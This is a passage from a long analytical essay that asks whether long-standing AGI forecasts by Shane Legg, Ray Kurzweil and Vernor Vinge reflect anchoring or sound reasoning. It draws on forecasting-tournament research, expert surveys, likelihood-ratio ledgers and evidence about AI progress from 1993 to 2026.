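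They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the square of the probability the forecaster gave to the wrong answer. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. The table groups the forecasters by how often and how much they updated. Discrimination measures how well their probabilities separate events that happen from events that don't, so higher is better.

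| Updating habit | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

Small updates and frequent updates were both associated with accuracy, but for different reasons. People who made small updates had better forecasts from the start, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters started no better than anyone else but improved while the question was open, and they followed more news. Atanasov and colleagues warn that telling people to make smaller updates would not help. When they recalculated the forecasts after shrinking every update by up to 30%, accuracy fell.

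They also distinguished leaving a forecast alone from returning to the question and entering the same number again, which they called a confirmation. The two look identical in a list of headline years. About 19% of the average person's forecasts were confirmations, and people who confirmed more often were slightly less accurate than others who updated as often and by as much.

This is a little surprising, since someone who confirms a forecast has at least looked at the question again. People who made small updates did not confirm more often, which counts against the innocent explanation that careful forecasters' changes are often so small that they round to zero. Deciding whether to change a forecast seems to be separate from deciding how much to change it.

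Legg's forecast stayed steady both through reviews and through a long period without any apparent review. At the end of 2009 he confirmed it and replaced the single year with a distribution. At the end of 2010 and again in 2011 he reviewed it and kept the same mode and mean. The record then has a gap of almost twelve years in which he seems to have left the forecast alone.

We can also treat AGI by the end of 2028 as a tournament question. Legg answered 50% in 2011, 50% in three later statements up to September 2026, and then 65% in November, if he meant the same deadline. Three of his five answers (60%) were confirmations, a rate more than two standard deviations above the tournament average.

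Legg's high confirmation rate counts against him, but only slightly. In the tournament, a rate that high would go with a Brier score only about 0.02 worse. The link became too weak to distinguish from chance once Atanasov and colleagues controlled for intelligence scores, and it did not appear among the superforecasters. Legg's later confirmations were mostly answers to interviewers who asked whether he still held his old view, while the tournament forecasters chose when to return to a question. His confirmations in 2010 and 2011 are more comparable to theirs, but by his own curve he had almost no reason to change his forecast that early. Those in 2025 and 2026 are more suspicious, because by then he needed favorable evidence to stay at 50%.

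### Legg's 90% interval and the experts who disagreed

Anchoring affects the width of a forecast as well as its center. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that people who have to give a range usually start with their best estimate and move outwards, but stop too soon. In most of the studies they reviewed, people gave ranges that they thought had a 98% chance of containing the true value, but about 30% of the true values fell outside. Statistically sophisticated people made the same mistake.

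Legg's interval of 2018 to 2036 fits this pattern. It extends only seven years before his long-standing best guess of 2025 and eleven years after it. His 2011 range was much wider, perhaps partly because of how the interviewer asked. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to name values that the group thought had a one-in-ten chance of being too high or too low, which is odds of nine to one. A second group saw those values and gave odds of only about three to one. If someone had asked Legg in 2009 for the chance that AGI would come after 2036, he might well have given more than the few percent that his interval allowed.

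This is why Carl Shulman was right to challenge Legg's 90% window on the grounds that other experts disagreed. The challenge is easier to assess with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose Legg's own reasoning gave the window 95%, and the experts who disagreed with him gave it 15%. If w is the weight he puts on his own reasoning, an overall figure of 90% requires

0.95w + 0.15(1 − w) = 0.90

which gives w = 0.94. He would have to think there was only about a 6% chance that the others had the better approach. With a weight of 70%, which is still quite confident, the window would get 71%.

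Legg did have a reason to trust his own approach. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that neuroscience was narrowing the search for an AGI design. People who did not follow that work would expect a longer search, which would explain why a typical AI researcher disagreed with him. It does much less to explain why Josh Tenenbaum disagreed, since Shulman named him for knowing both AI and neuroscience well.

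When Legg dismissed cognitive science, Tenenbaum's field, Shulman asked how much of it he had read. Legg said he hadn't read a lot, but he kept coming across it, and the sample papers people had sent him a few years earlier seemed "almost like philosophy rather than science". That impression is a reason to doubt the field, but it is weak grounds for being 94% sure that its experts had nothing to teach him about when AGI would arrive.

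Some forecasts were much later than Legg's. In a survey of 26 contributors to a book on emerging technologies, backed by the US National Science Foundation, the median date for AI equivalent to the human brain was 2085. Shulman's own median was 2083 in about 2013. After the progress of the last few years, those dates look much too late, and Legg's looks far better. But Shulman was questioning Legg's interval, which could have been too narrow for what Legg knew even if AGI arrives within it. His criticism shows that Legg gave too little weight to other people's opinions, but it doesn't show that he ignored news, which is a related but separate fault.

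### How an anchored date can look right

An anchored forecaster can end up with a reasonable date if the good and bad news she ignores cancel out. Suppose two forecasters both start by giving AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date. Over the first ten years AI disappoints, with a combined likelihood ratio of one third, and over the next ten it does well, with a ratio of 3. The attentive forecaster falls to 25% and then returns to 50%, while the anchored one ignores the evidence and stays at 50% throughout.

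The two forecasts differed for most of the twenty years, and anyone who relied on the anchored one in the tenth year would have been badly informed. They agreed at the end only because the good and bad news balanced out, which the anchored forecaster did nothing to check. If the second decade had been as disappointing as the first, the attentive forecaster would have dropped to 10%, while the anchored one would still have said 50%.

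Luck also affects whose forecasts we remember. Suppose twenty people each pick a year at random between 2001 and 2100 and never change it. There is a 64% chance that at least one picks a year within any given five-year period. If AGI arrives in that period, that person will look consistent and farsighted, and few people will write about the others. Kurzweil, Legg and Vinge did not pick at random, but we are discussing them partly because their dates still looked plausible in the 2020s. People who spent decades predicting AGI for a year that has already passed, such as 2001, attract less interest.

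### Why steadiness alone is weak evidence

Most of the evidence for anchoring comes from much shorter forecasts. Half of the tournament questions closed within 81 days, and thirty years is about 135 times as long. The tournament forecasters also learned their scores on dozens of questions, whereas someone with an AGI date gets no final score for decades. This lack of feedback could arguably make anchoring worse. But frequent updating may have been more useful in the tournament than it would be for AGI, because a head of state may fall ill or lose a vote within 81 days, while much of the AI news in any 81 days has little bearing on a forecast for 2029. Atanasov and colleagues also caution that their results may not carry over to fields where large shifts are common.

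Forecasters can also err by changing their forecasts too much. In the tournament, 65% of forecasters would have had a better final forecast if they had made larger changes, which suggests they reacted too little. But by Augenblick and Rabin's measure, the same forecasters' probabilities moved too much on average over the life of a question. Both results can be true because the first concerns only the final forecasts, while the second includes all the movement back and forth.

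Later work on economic forecasts also complicates Nordhaus's result. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) considers cases in which successive revisions are negatively correlated, so that forecasters tend to reverse their last change. In *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, Bastianello and Imas (2025) report that surveys of economic and financial forecasts mostly show overreaction, which increases with the horizon. They also report more underreaction when the forecast quantity changes slowly and persistently. An AGI date has a very long horizon, which suggests overreaction, but the forecasters based it on a very persistent trend in computing, which suggests underreaction. So we can't tell from general findings about forecasters which error to expect from Kurzweil or Legg.

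Steadiness is weak evidence of anchoring. Suppose an anchored forecaster has a 95% chance of naming the same year for twenty years, and a forecaster with sound reasons has a 60% chance. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, which would raise a 50% probability of anchoring to 61%. Under the rule on movement and uncertainty, even a perfectly rational forecaster can go decades with almost no movement. To judge whether the forecasters were anchored, we need to look at what they said besides the year.

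### Signs that would separate anchoring from a robust date

A date is robust if the forecaster would have changed it for a good reason but never found one. We can't observe what someone would have done, but some of what forecasters say and do can be evidence that their date is robust rather than anchored.

| What to check | If the forecaster is anchored | If the date is robust |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the date | Names none, or explains it away when it appears | Names it in advance and moves the date if it appears |
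| Interim predictions | Makes few or vague ones, and a miss has no effect | Makes specific ones with deadlines, and a miss affects the date |
| Reasons | Replaces them without comment and keeps the year | Keeps them, or says which one failed and what follows |
| Figures behind the date | Changes them without changing the year | Moves the year, or explains why it should stay |

The evidence has to be specific, and the forecaster has to name it before knowing whether it will appear. In 2009 Legg added to his forecast that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did. He may be right, but such a prediction makes a date harder to refute, because the forecaster can treat doubts that the forecast came true as something he expected. When others announced AGI in September 2026, Legg was among those who denied that it had arrived. Vinge's statement that hardware might level off in the early 2000s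 is much more useful, since anyone could have checked it.

An interim prediction is a forecast by the same person, based on the same reasoning, that falls due before the AGI date. Legg's estimate of supercomputer speeds for 2020 is one, and he added another about AI itself in his 2011 review. A correct interim prediction supports the AGI date only if the result was in real doubt. Suppose a forecaster with a sound model gets each interim prediction right 80% of the time, and one without a model gets it right half the time. Getting four out of five right then favors the sound model by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6. The one miss may be more informative than the four correct predictions if we know how the forecaster responded to it.

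A forecaster's reasons are harder to judge, because a good forecaster should sometimes change them. Thirty years of research will show that some of the original reasons were wrong, and someone who repeats them all unchanged may not have been paying attention. A forecaster who changes his reasons should acknowledge it and work out the effect on the date. If a new argument gives the same year as the old one, he should be able to show how, for instance because software turned out harder than he expected and hardware cheaper. Without such an explanation, he is more likely to be anchored the more often his reasons change while the year stays the same.

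## Whether good and bad news about AI balanced out

If the good and bad news about AI since the 1990s cancelled out, a forecaster who followed the news closely would have ended up at their original date, as would one who was anchored to that date. Otherwise, a forecaster who kept both the date and the same confidence in it needs some other justification. To find out, we have to consider how the news should have shifted a forecast date between 2028 and 2030.

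The events don't settle this on their own, because people who agree about what happened can still disagree about its likelihood ratio.

### 1993 to 2011: cheaper computers and little general ability

Computing became cheaper in these years, and AI systems showed almost no general ability. A forecaster who relied on the hardware trend had already expected prices to fall, so the drop should have made her only slightly more confident. The lack of general ability should have made her less confident, but probably not by much. Suppose that in 1993 she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. She thinks the chance that machines will still show no general ability in 2011 is 80% if AGI arrives by 2030 and 95% if it arrives later. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, which lowers her probability of AGI by 2030 from 50% to 46%.

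She would have to lower her forecast further if she had expected early signs. A ratio of 0.6 would take it down to 38%, but to justify that ratio she would need to have given early signs a 43% chance of appearing by 2011, assuming AGI was on course for 2030. People disagreed about how likely early signs were. Those who thought AI mainly lacked fast computers didn't expect any yet, while those who thought it lacked ideas had seen eighteen years pass without the right ideas appearing.

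Experts at the end of this period expected a much later date than Legg did. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave even odds that such machines would exist by some date between 2040 and 2050, 12 to 22 years after Legg's date of 2028.

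### 2012 to 2019: spending outran prices

Deep learning was good news for an early date because one general method, training large neural networks on data, worked for images, speech and games. AlphaGo's 2016 victory came about a decade earlier than many computer Go experts had expected. But AlphaGo could only play Go, so someone who doubted that such systems would ever become general could still doubt it.

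For a forecaster who relied on hardware, the bigger news was the growth in training computation. The network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³, or 600,000 times as many. That is about 19 doublings in under eight years, or one every five months. If computation per dollar doubled every eighteen months, falling prices would explain only five of them. The other fourteen came mostly from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. Through falling prices alone, those fourteen doublings would have taken another 21 years.

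A forecaster who had counted only on falling prices should therefore have moved her date earlier, though not simply by 21 years. Any sensible forecaster would have expected somebody to eventually spend more than the price of two gaming graphics cards, so the size of the change depends on how much spending she had already assumed.

Legg had assumed a lot of hardware progress, at least implicitly. His 2009 graph tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, and he expected one to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in about 2011. At full speed, that machine could have done the computation used to train GPT-3 in six months. His graph therefore put the necessary hardware about nine years before GPT-3. The later change was that companies became willing to devote so much computation to a single neural network.

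Kurzweil's schedule also allowed for large budgets. Ten million dollars buys 10,000 of his 1,000-dollar computers, which is equivalent to about 13 doublings in computing power. At one doubling a year, a buyer with that much money would match a brain in 2010, the date he gave for supercomputers, while a 1,000-dollar computer would do so in 2023.

Even so, the surge in spending should have moved both men's dates earlier, because in 2009 it was quite possible that nobody would pay for training on this scale for decades, which would have made AGI by 2030 much less likely. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI by 2030 a 50% chance, and thought that such a surge had a 60% chance of happening by 2020 if AGI was coming by 2030 and a 40% chance otherwise. Seeing the surge should raise her estimate from 50% to 60%.

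To stay at 50%, the forecaster would need bad news of about the same size. The price of computing fell more slowly than Kurzweil's curve predicted, but that would delay AGI only if AGI had to be cheap. On his curve, computing power per dollar should have doubled about eight times between 2012 and 2020, and by most estimates it doubled only three or four times for graphics chips. The computing power used in the largest training runs still doubled 19 times, far more than the eight on his curve. If any bad news offset the surge in spending, it must have been about software, meaning that general ability turned out to need more training, or better algorithms, than the forecaster had thought.

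Higher spending also changes the shape of a forecast. Companies can multiply their budgets by ten only a few times before they run out of money, and after that training has to grow more slowly. So if AGI doesn't arrive while budgets are growing this fast, the chance of it arriving in any one year should fall afterwards. For someone who forecasts AGI in 2028 or 2030, this makes arrival around that date more likely, but it also makes a very long delay more likely if those years pass without AGI.

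Most AI researchers did not change their dates much either. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts asked them almost identical questions about when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the first survey and by 2059 in the second. As a group, they were almost as steady as Legg through AlphaGo, the transformer and GPT-3, but their date was about thirty years later than his.

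### 2020 to 2024: language models

Language models were stronger evidence for an early date than anything before them. Systems trained mainly to predict text could also write, translate, program and pass exams, which was much closer to general ability than winning at Go. Nearly everyone who published a revised forecast in these years moved to an earlier date.

In the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers the AI Impacts question for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers' answers now put even odds at 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives 2060 as the year from the 2022 survey, so the forecast moved 13 years earlier in about one year.

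The wording of the question changed the forecast more than the year's news did. Grace and colleagues also asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every human occupation, which sounds much the same as doing every task. The date for even odds was 2116, 69 years later than for every task. Adamczewski reworked the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The surveys are therefore better evidence of which way opinion moved than of when AGI will arrive.

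Some individuals changed their forecasts much more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, have listed their past estimates in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2018 and about 2050 in early 2020. In November 2020, a few months after GPT-3 came out, he gave about a 50% chance that the world would pass a point of no return by 2030. By the end of 2022 his median was 2027. Lifland's estimate went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in July 2022, because language models had done much better than he expected on two sets of exam-style questions. By December 2024 his estimate was 2032.

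The AGI forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers, also moved decades earlier. According to the Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, it went from about fifty years away in 2020 to a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. Another page of the Longterm Wiki gives the median as November 2027. Metaculus has more than one AGI question, with easier and harder definitions, so the two pages may be reporting different ones.

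Forecasts based on computing power did not always give early dates. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report known as Bio Anchors. She used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI, and then when somebody could afford it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her median was 2053, and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, brought it to 2043. The essay judges that her estimates of the computation required fit what has happened since 2020 quite well, but that even 2043 now feels late. If the requirement was about right and the date was too late, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms must have grown faster than forecast. That gave Cotra a reason to move her date earlier, and it should do the same for anyone else whose date depended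 on computing power, unless they had already expected such fast growth.

These years also brought some evidence against an early date for AGI. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing speed implies that a person's brain performs about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in its first twenty years. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. GPT-4 still was not AGI, since it made things up and could not learn a job by doing it. A forecaster who had thought that twenty years' worth of brain computation might well be enough for AGI should have moved her date later.

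So people who agreed on the facts could still disagree about how good the news was. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives an example. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take several decades, while Lifland expected it around 2031 at the time. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how far they think benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, measure progress towards AGI. Someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of that progress can see scores rise very quickly and rightly keep a late date.

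### 2025 and 2026: slower, then much faster

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to about 75%. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 AI systems would solve 85% of the problems on a standard programming test, but the best system solved 74.5%. AI companies' revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

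Kokotajlo and Lifland took this as bad news. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 in January 2025 to the end of 2030 a year later, and Lifland's from 2031 in April 2025 to the beginning of 2035. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also reported disappointing progress, based on the time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, which was faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days but somewhat slower than the author had expected.

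Todd found that most other people had expected too little progress over largely the same period. His own forecasts from August 2025 were more optimistic than most but still too low. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says his forecasts were too low partly because nobody could tell in early 2025 whether a faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. Developments that the heads of AI companies expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

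Progress in 2025 was therefore bad news for Kokotajlo and good news for a typical AI researcher, because they had expected different things. The same must apply to the three older forecasts. Someone with a date of 2028 or 2029 should have moved it earlier or later depending on how much they thought AI would be able to do three or four years before AGI. None of the three forecasters had published an estimate detailed enough to show which.

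In 2026 the news about AI was good even by the standards of people who had expected fast progress. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts for an "automated coder" earlier. An automated coder is an AI so good that an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give up using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They now thought the time horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Both men moved their median dates for AGI earlier by about a year and a half.

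AI advanced in mathematics faster than almost everybody expected. According to Todd, the median estimate in a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. A year later, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), a panel of 277 experts forecast an easier milestone, AI giving substantial help with a Millennium Prize problem, and gave it a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI systems' solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

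This was good news about mathematics, but its likelihood ratio for AGI is harder to judge. Mathematical proofs are easy to check, so AI systems can practise on them and correct their own mistakes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes something similar in software. The time horizon seems to be about twenty times longer on programming tasks with easily checked results than on METR's usual tasks, while the author had expected it to be about four times longer. An AI that is superhuman where answers are easy to check and ordinary elsewhere could exist in 2026 whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2040, so a mathematical breakthrough should change a forecast less than its size suggests.

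AI's contribution to AI research affects the date more directly because it can speed up everything else. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean review of AGI forecasts, reports that Anthropic's model Claude led less than 1% of the company's model development work in February 2026 and 26% in August, by the company's internal measure. In November METR, which tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

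After changing their forecasts only slightly in August, they now made a large change. All of them thought that in 2027 AI would probably be able to replace an AI company's human researchers, assuming nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every cognitive task would arrive before 2028. Such AI is close to what Legg calls full AGI. Fifteen days later, Legg moved to 65% for minimal AGI, which is easier to reach.

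There are reasons not to rely too heavily on METR's estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report just before selling shares to the public and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists many people who changed their forecasts in response to the report, including Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, as well as many sceptics. These revisions do not independently confirm the estimate, because they all respond to the same report.

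### How the revised forecasts compare

The table gives the median dates of forecasters who did revise their forecasts, and the year they made each one. The last row is a single estimate from a panel of experts. Some of the early individual forecasts were for slightly different events, such as Kokotajlo's "point of no return".

| Forecaster | Event | Median date (when given) |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 (2016), about 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023) |
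| Metaculus | AGI, by the site's own tests | About 2070 (2020), 2031 (latest reported) |
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2070 (2018), 2050 and then 2030 (2020), 2027 (2022), end of 2030 (January 2026), mid-2029 (April 2026) |
| Lifland | The same | 2060 (2021), 2050 (2022), 2031 (April 2025), start of 2035 (January 2026), mid-2033 (April 2026) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (2026) |

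The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The event being forecast was more than half of the panel agreeing that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen by then, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

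So the panel's unconditional median for AGI is about 2057, not 2050. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 50/80, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. By 2039, the overall chance is only 0.8 × 25%, or 20%.

The definition explains some of the gap with Legg's 2028, because matching a typical person is much easier than outperforming 90% of professionals in every office job. It doesn't explain all of it, because Legg expected even full AGI between 2031 and 2034. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before that autumn's mathematical results and METR's report. Its experts expected the longest time horizon, at 80% reliability, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on an Anthropic model before the survey closed.

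Among experts who answered both times, the average forecast of how much AI would affect society by 2040 had risen slightly over the previous nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. Opinions on the panel also vary a great deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the median of 2050 does not represent general agreement.

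Forecasters who revise their dates can also do it badly. Each change Lifland lists up to April 2025 moved his date earlier. Nordhaus found the same pattern among economic forecasters who take in news too slowly. Lifland gives some of the reasons. In 2021 he discounted early dates because he thought people who work on AI safety were biased towards them, and in 2024 he moved his date earlier at least partly because he was spending time with people who had early dates.

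Kokotajlo's changes came in runs too. His median moved earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and earlier three times after that. Eight of the ten changes after the first were in the same direction as the one before. If a coin toss had decided the direction of each change, eight or more would match about one time in eighteen. The sample is small, and part of the move in 2025 was probably just due to another year passing without AGI. Still, the runs suggest that he too was taking in some of the news gradually.

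Since November 2020, however, all of Kokotajlo's listed medians have fallen between 2027 and the end of 2030. Someone who had said 2028 throughout and never read the news would have stayed within three years of a forecaster who follows AI full time. So for someone who already had a date near 2030 in 2020, the news of the next five years more or less balanced out. It had not balanced out between 2018 and November 2020, when Kokotajlo's median moved from 2070 to 2030.

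### An illustrative ledger

We can combine the periods by adding log-odds, because logarithms turn the multiplication of likelihood ratios into addition. Good news raises the total and bad news lowers it. With logarithms to base 2, a likelihood ratio of 2 counts as +1 and a ratio of one half as −1. A total of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, +1 to 67%, +2 to 80% and +3 to 89%.

The table starts in 1993 with a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. The ratios are invented to show how a fairly cautious reader and a more easily impressed one might score the same history. They are not estimates of how strong the evidence was.

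| News | Cautious reader: ratio | Log-odds | Impressed reader: ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2011: little general ability | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 1993–2011: computing gets cheaper | 1.1 | +0.1 | 1.1 | +0.1 |
| 2012–2019: deep learning and Go | 1.3 | +0.4 | 1.5 | +0.6 |
| 2012–2019: surge in spending on training | 1.2 | +0.3 | 2 | +1.0 |
| 2020–2024: language models | 1.5 | +0.6 | 2.5 | +1.3 |
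| 2020–2024: gaps that remain despite huge training runs | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 2025–2026: agents, proofs, AI doing AI research | 1.8 | +0.8 | 3 | +1.6 |
| No AGI by December 2026 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| **Total** | **About 1** | **0.0** | **7.9** | **+3.0** |
| **Chance of AGI by the end of 2029** | | **49%** | | **89%** |

The last piece of news is that time has passed without AGI. A ratio of 0.5 means that if AGI was going to arrive by the end of 2029, there was an even chance it would have arrived before now.

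For the cautious reader, the news balances out. Her probability falls to 40% in 2011, returns to about 50% by 2019 and stays close to that, so an unchanged 50% is correct at the end but would not have been correct throughout. This resembles Legg's record up to 2023, when everything he had learned since 2009 seemed to have a combined ratio of about 1. The impressed reader's probability rises from 47% in 2011 to 73% in 2019 and 84% in 2024. If she still said 50% today, she would be ignoring most of what she believes about the evidence.

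The two readers disagree only modestly on each line, with one ratio at most 1.7 times the other. Nobody could prove that the spending surge deserved a ratio of 2 rather than 1.2. But the readers differ in the same direction almost every time, and the differences multiply. Whether the news balanced out therefore depends on judgments too fine to settle from the record.

The impressed reader may be counting some things twice. Language models were partly a result of the spending surge, so someone who had already adjusted her forecast for the spending should have been less surprised by the models. If we leave out her line for spending, her total falls to about +2, or 80%. She would still need to count much less of the news to get back to 50%.

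The passage of time without AGI could also count for more. Legg's 2009 curve gives it a ratio of about 0.27, because he thought that if AGI was coming by 2029, it would probably have arrived by now. With that ratio, the cautious reader ends at 34% and the impressed reader at 81%. A forecaster with Legg's curve and the cautious reader's opinions should have become less confident in the date.

### When the consensus catches up with an old date

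Metaculus and the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now give dates close to those Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg gave decades ago. This is some evidence that the old reasoning was good. If computing power largely determines when AGI arrives, we would expect people who doubted this to move towards those dates as computing power grew. The surveys of 2012 to 2022 gave dates decades later, so on present evidence the three were closer than most experts.

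If an unchanged forecast matches the current consensus, that doesn't show that the forecasters followed the news, because a moving consensus can reach a fixed date by itself. The match also doesn't show that AGI will arrive on that date. The consensus has moved by decades within a few years and could move back, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still forecast 2050 this spring.

The agreement is also a problem for a date that stayed fixed. If the news since 2020 was good enough to bring other people's forecasts forward by thirty years, it should have led someone who already predicted 2028 to choose an even earlier date, or at least made them much more confident.

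The arrival of impressive language models might not have moved a forecaster's AGI date much if the forecaster had already ruled out a long wait. Suppose these models had a 60% chance of appearing when they did if AGI is coming by 2030, a 50% chance if it is coming in the 2030s, and a 15% chance if it is coming later. A forecaster who had ruled out the later dates would change their forecast only slightly, while one who had thought them likely would move it earlier.

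| | AGI by 2030 | In the 2030s | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide forecast, before | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Wide forecast, after | 33% | 28% | 39% |
| Narrow forecast, before | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Narrow forecast, after | 66% | 32% | 1% |

The forecaster with the wide forecast more than doubles her probability for 2030, and her median moves from some time after 2040 to about 2036. The forecaster with the narrow forecast raises hers by six percentage points and has no reason to change her forecast year. Both have updated correctly on the same news. The news is mostly evidence against a long wait, which already had very little probability in the narrow forecast, and it does little to distinguish the late 2020s from the 2030s.

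Legg's 2009 curve was narrow in this way, with only about 5% of its probability after 2040, so he could reasonably have reacted much less to language models than Metaculus did. But this defense depends on whether he had good grounds for giving a long wait so little probability, and Shulman challenged that part of his forecast. Legg's 2011 percentiles left a 10% chance of AGI arriving after 2050, so the same news should have changed that forecast more.

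## Whether the forecasters' interim predictions and reasons held up

Legg's narrow range of dates and Kurzweil's single year were reasonable only if the two men had good grounds for them. If Legg, Kurzweil and Vinge reasoned soundly, most of their interim predictions should have come true.

### Legg: an exaflop computer and a "proto-AGI"

In 2009 Legg predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second, or one exaflop, by 2020, as measured by the Linpack test. The TOP500 project uses the same test to rank the world's fastest machines. TOP500's *Highlights* (2020) lists Japan's Fugaku as the leader in November 2020 at 442 petaflops, a little under half of what Legg expected. The first machine on the list to pass an exaflop was Frontier, in the United States, which reached 1.102 exaflops in May 2022, according to TOP500's *ORNL’s Frontier First to Break the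 Exaflop Ceiling* (2022).

The milestone therefore came about seventeen months later than Legg predicted, which is a small error given how fast supercomputers were improving. The leading machine ran at about 1.8 petaflops when he wrote, so he was predicting roughly nine doublings in eleven years, and there were eight. Linpack also requires more precise arithmetic than neural networks do. On a test that allows the lower precision common in AI, Fugaku had already reached 2 exaflops by November 2020. Legg chose Linpack, so he still missed, but the miss is weak evidence about whether AI researchers had the computing power he expected.

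The choice of measure matters even more for Legg's other hardware prediction, 10²⁰ operations per second before 2030. China's LineShine took the lead in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), and kept it in November with the same score, which is 45 times too slow. The Linpack record has grown only fivefold in six years, and at that pace it would reach 10²⁰ in about 2041, about a decade after Legg's date. The best lower-precision score was 16.7 exaflops, and the same extrapolation gives 2031. But AI companies build clusters that don't appear on the list. Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024. A cluster that size has a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ low-precision operations per second, so by this measure Legg's date was several years too late.

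His prediction about AI itself is a better test, because he thought algorithms were the main obstacle. On 31 December 2011, in the post that left his AGI date unchanged, he wrote that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, essentially all learned, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

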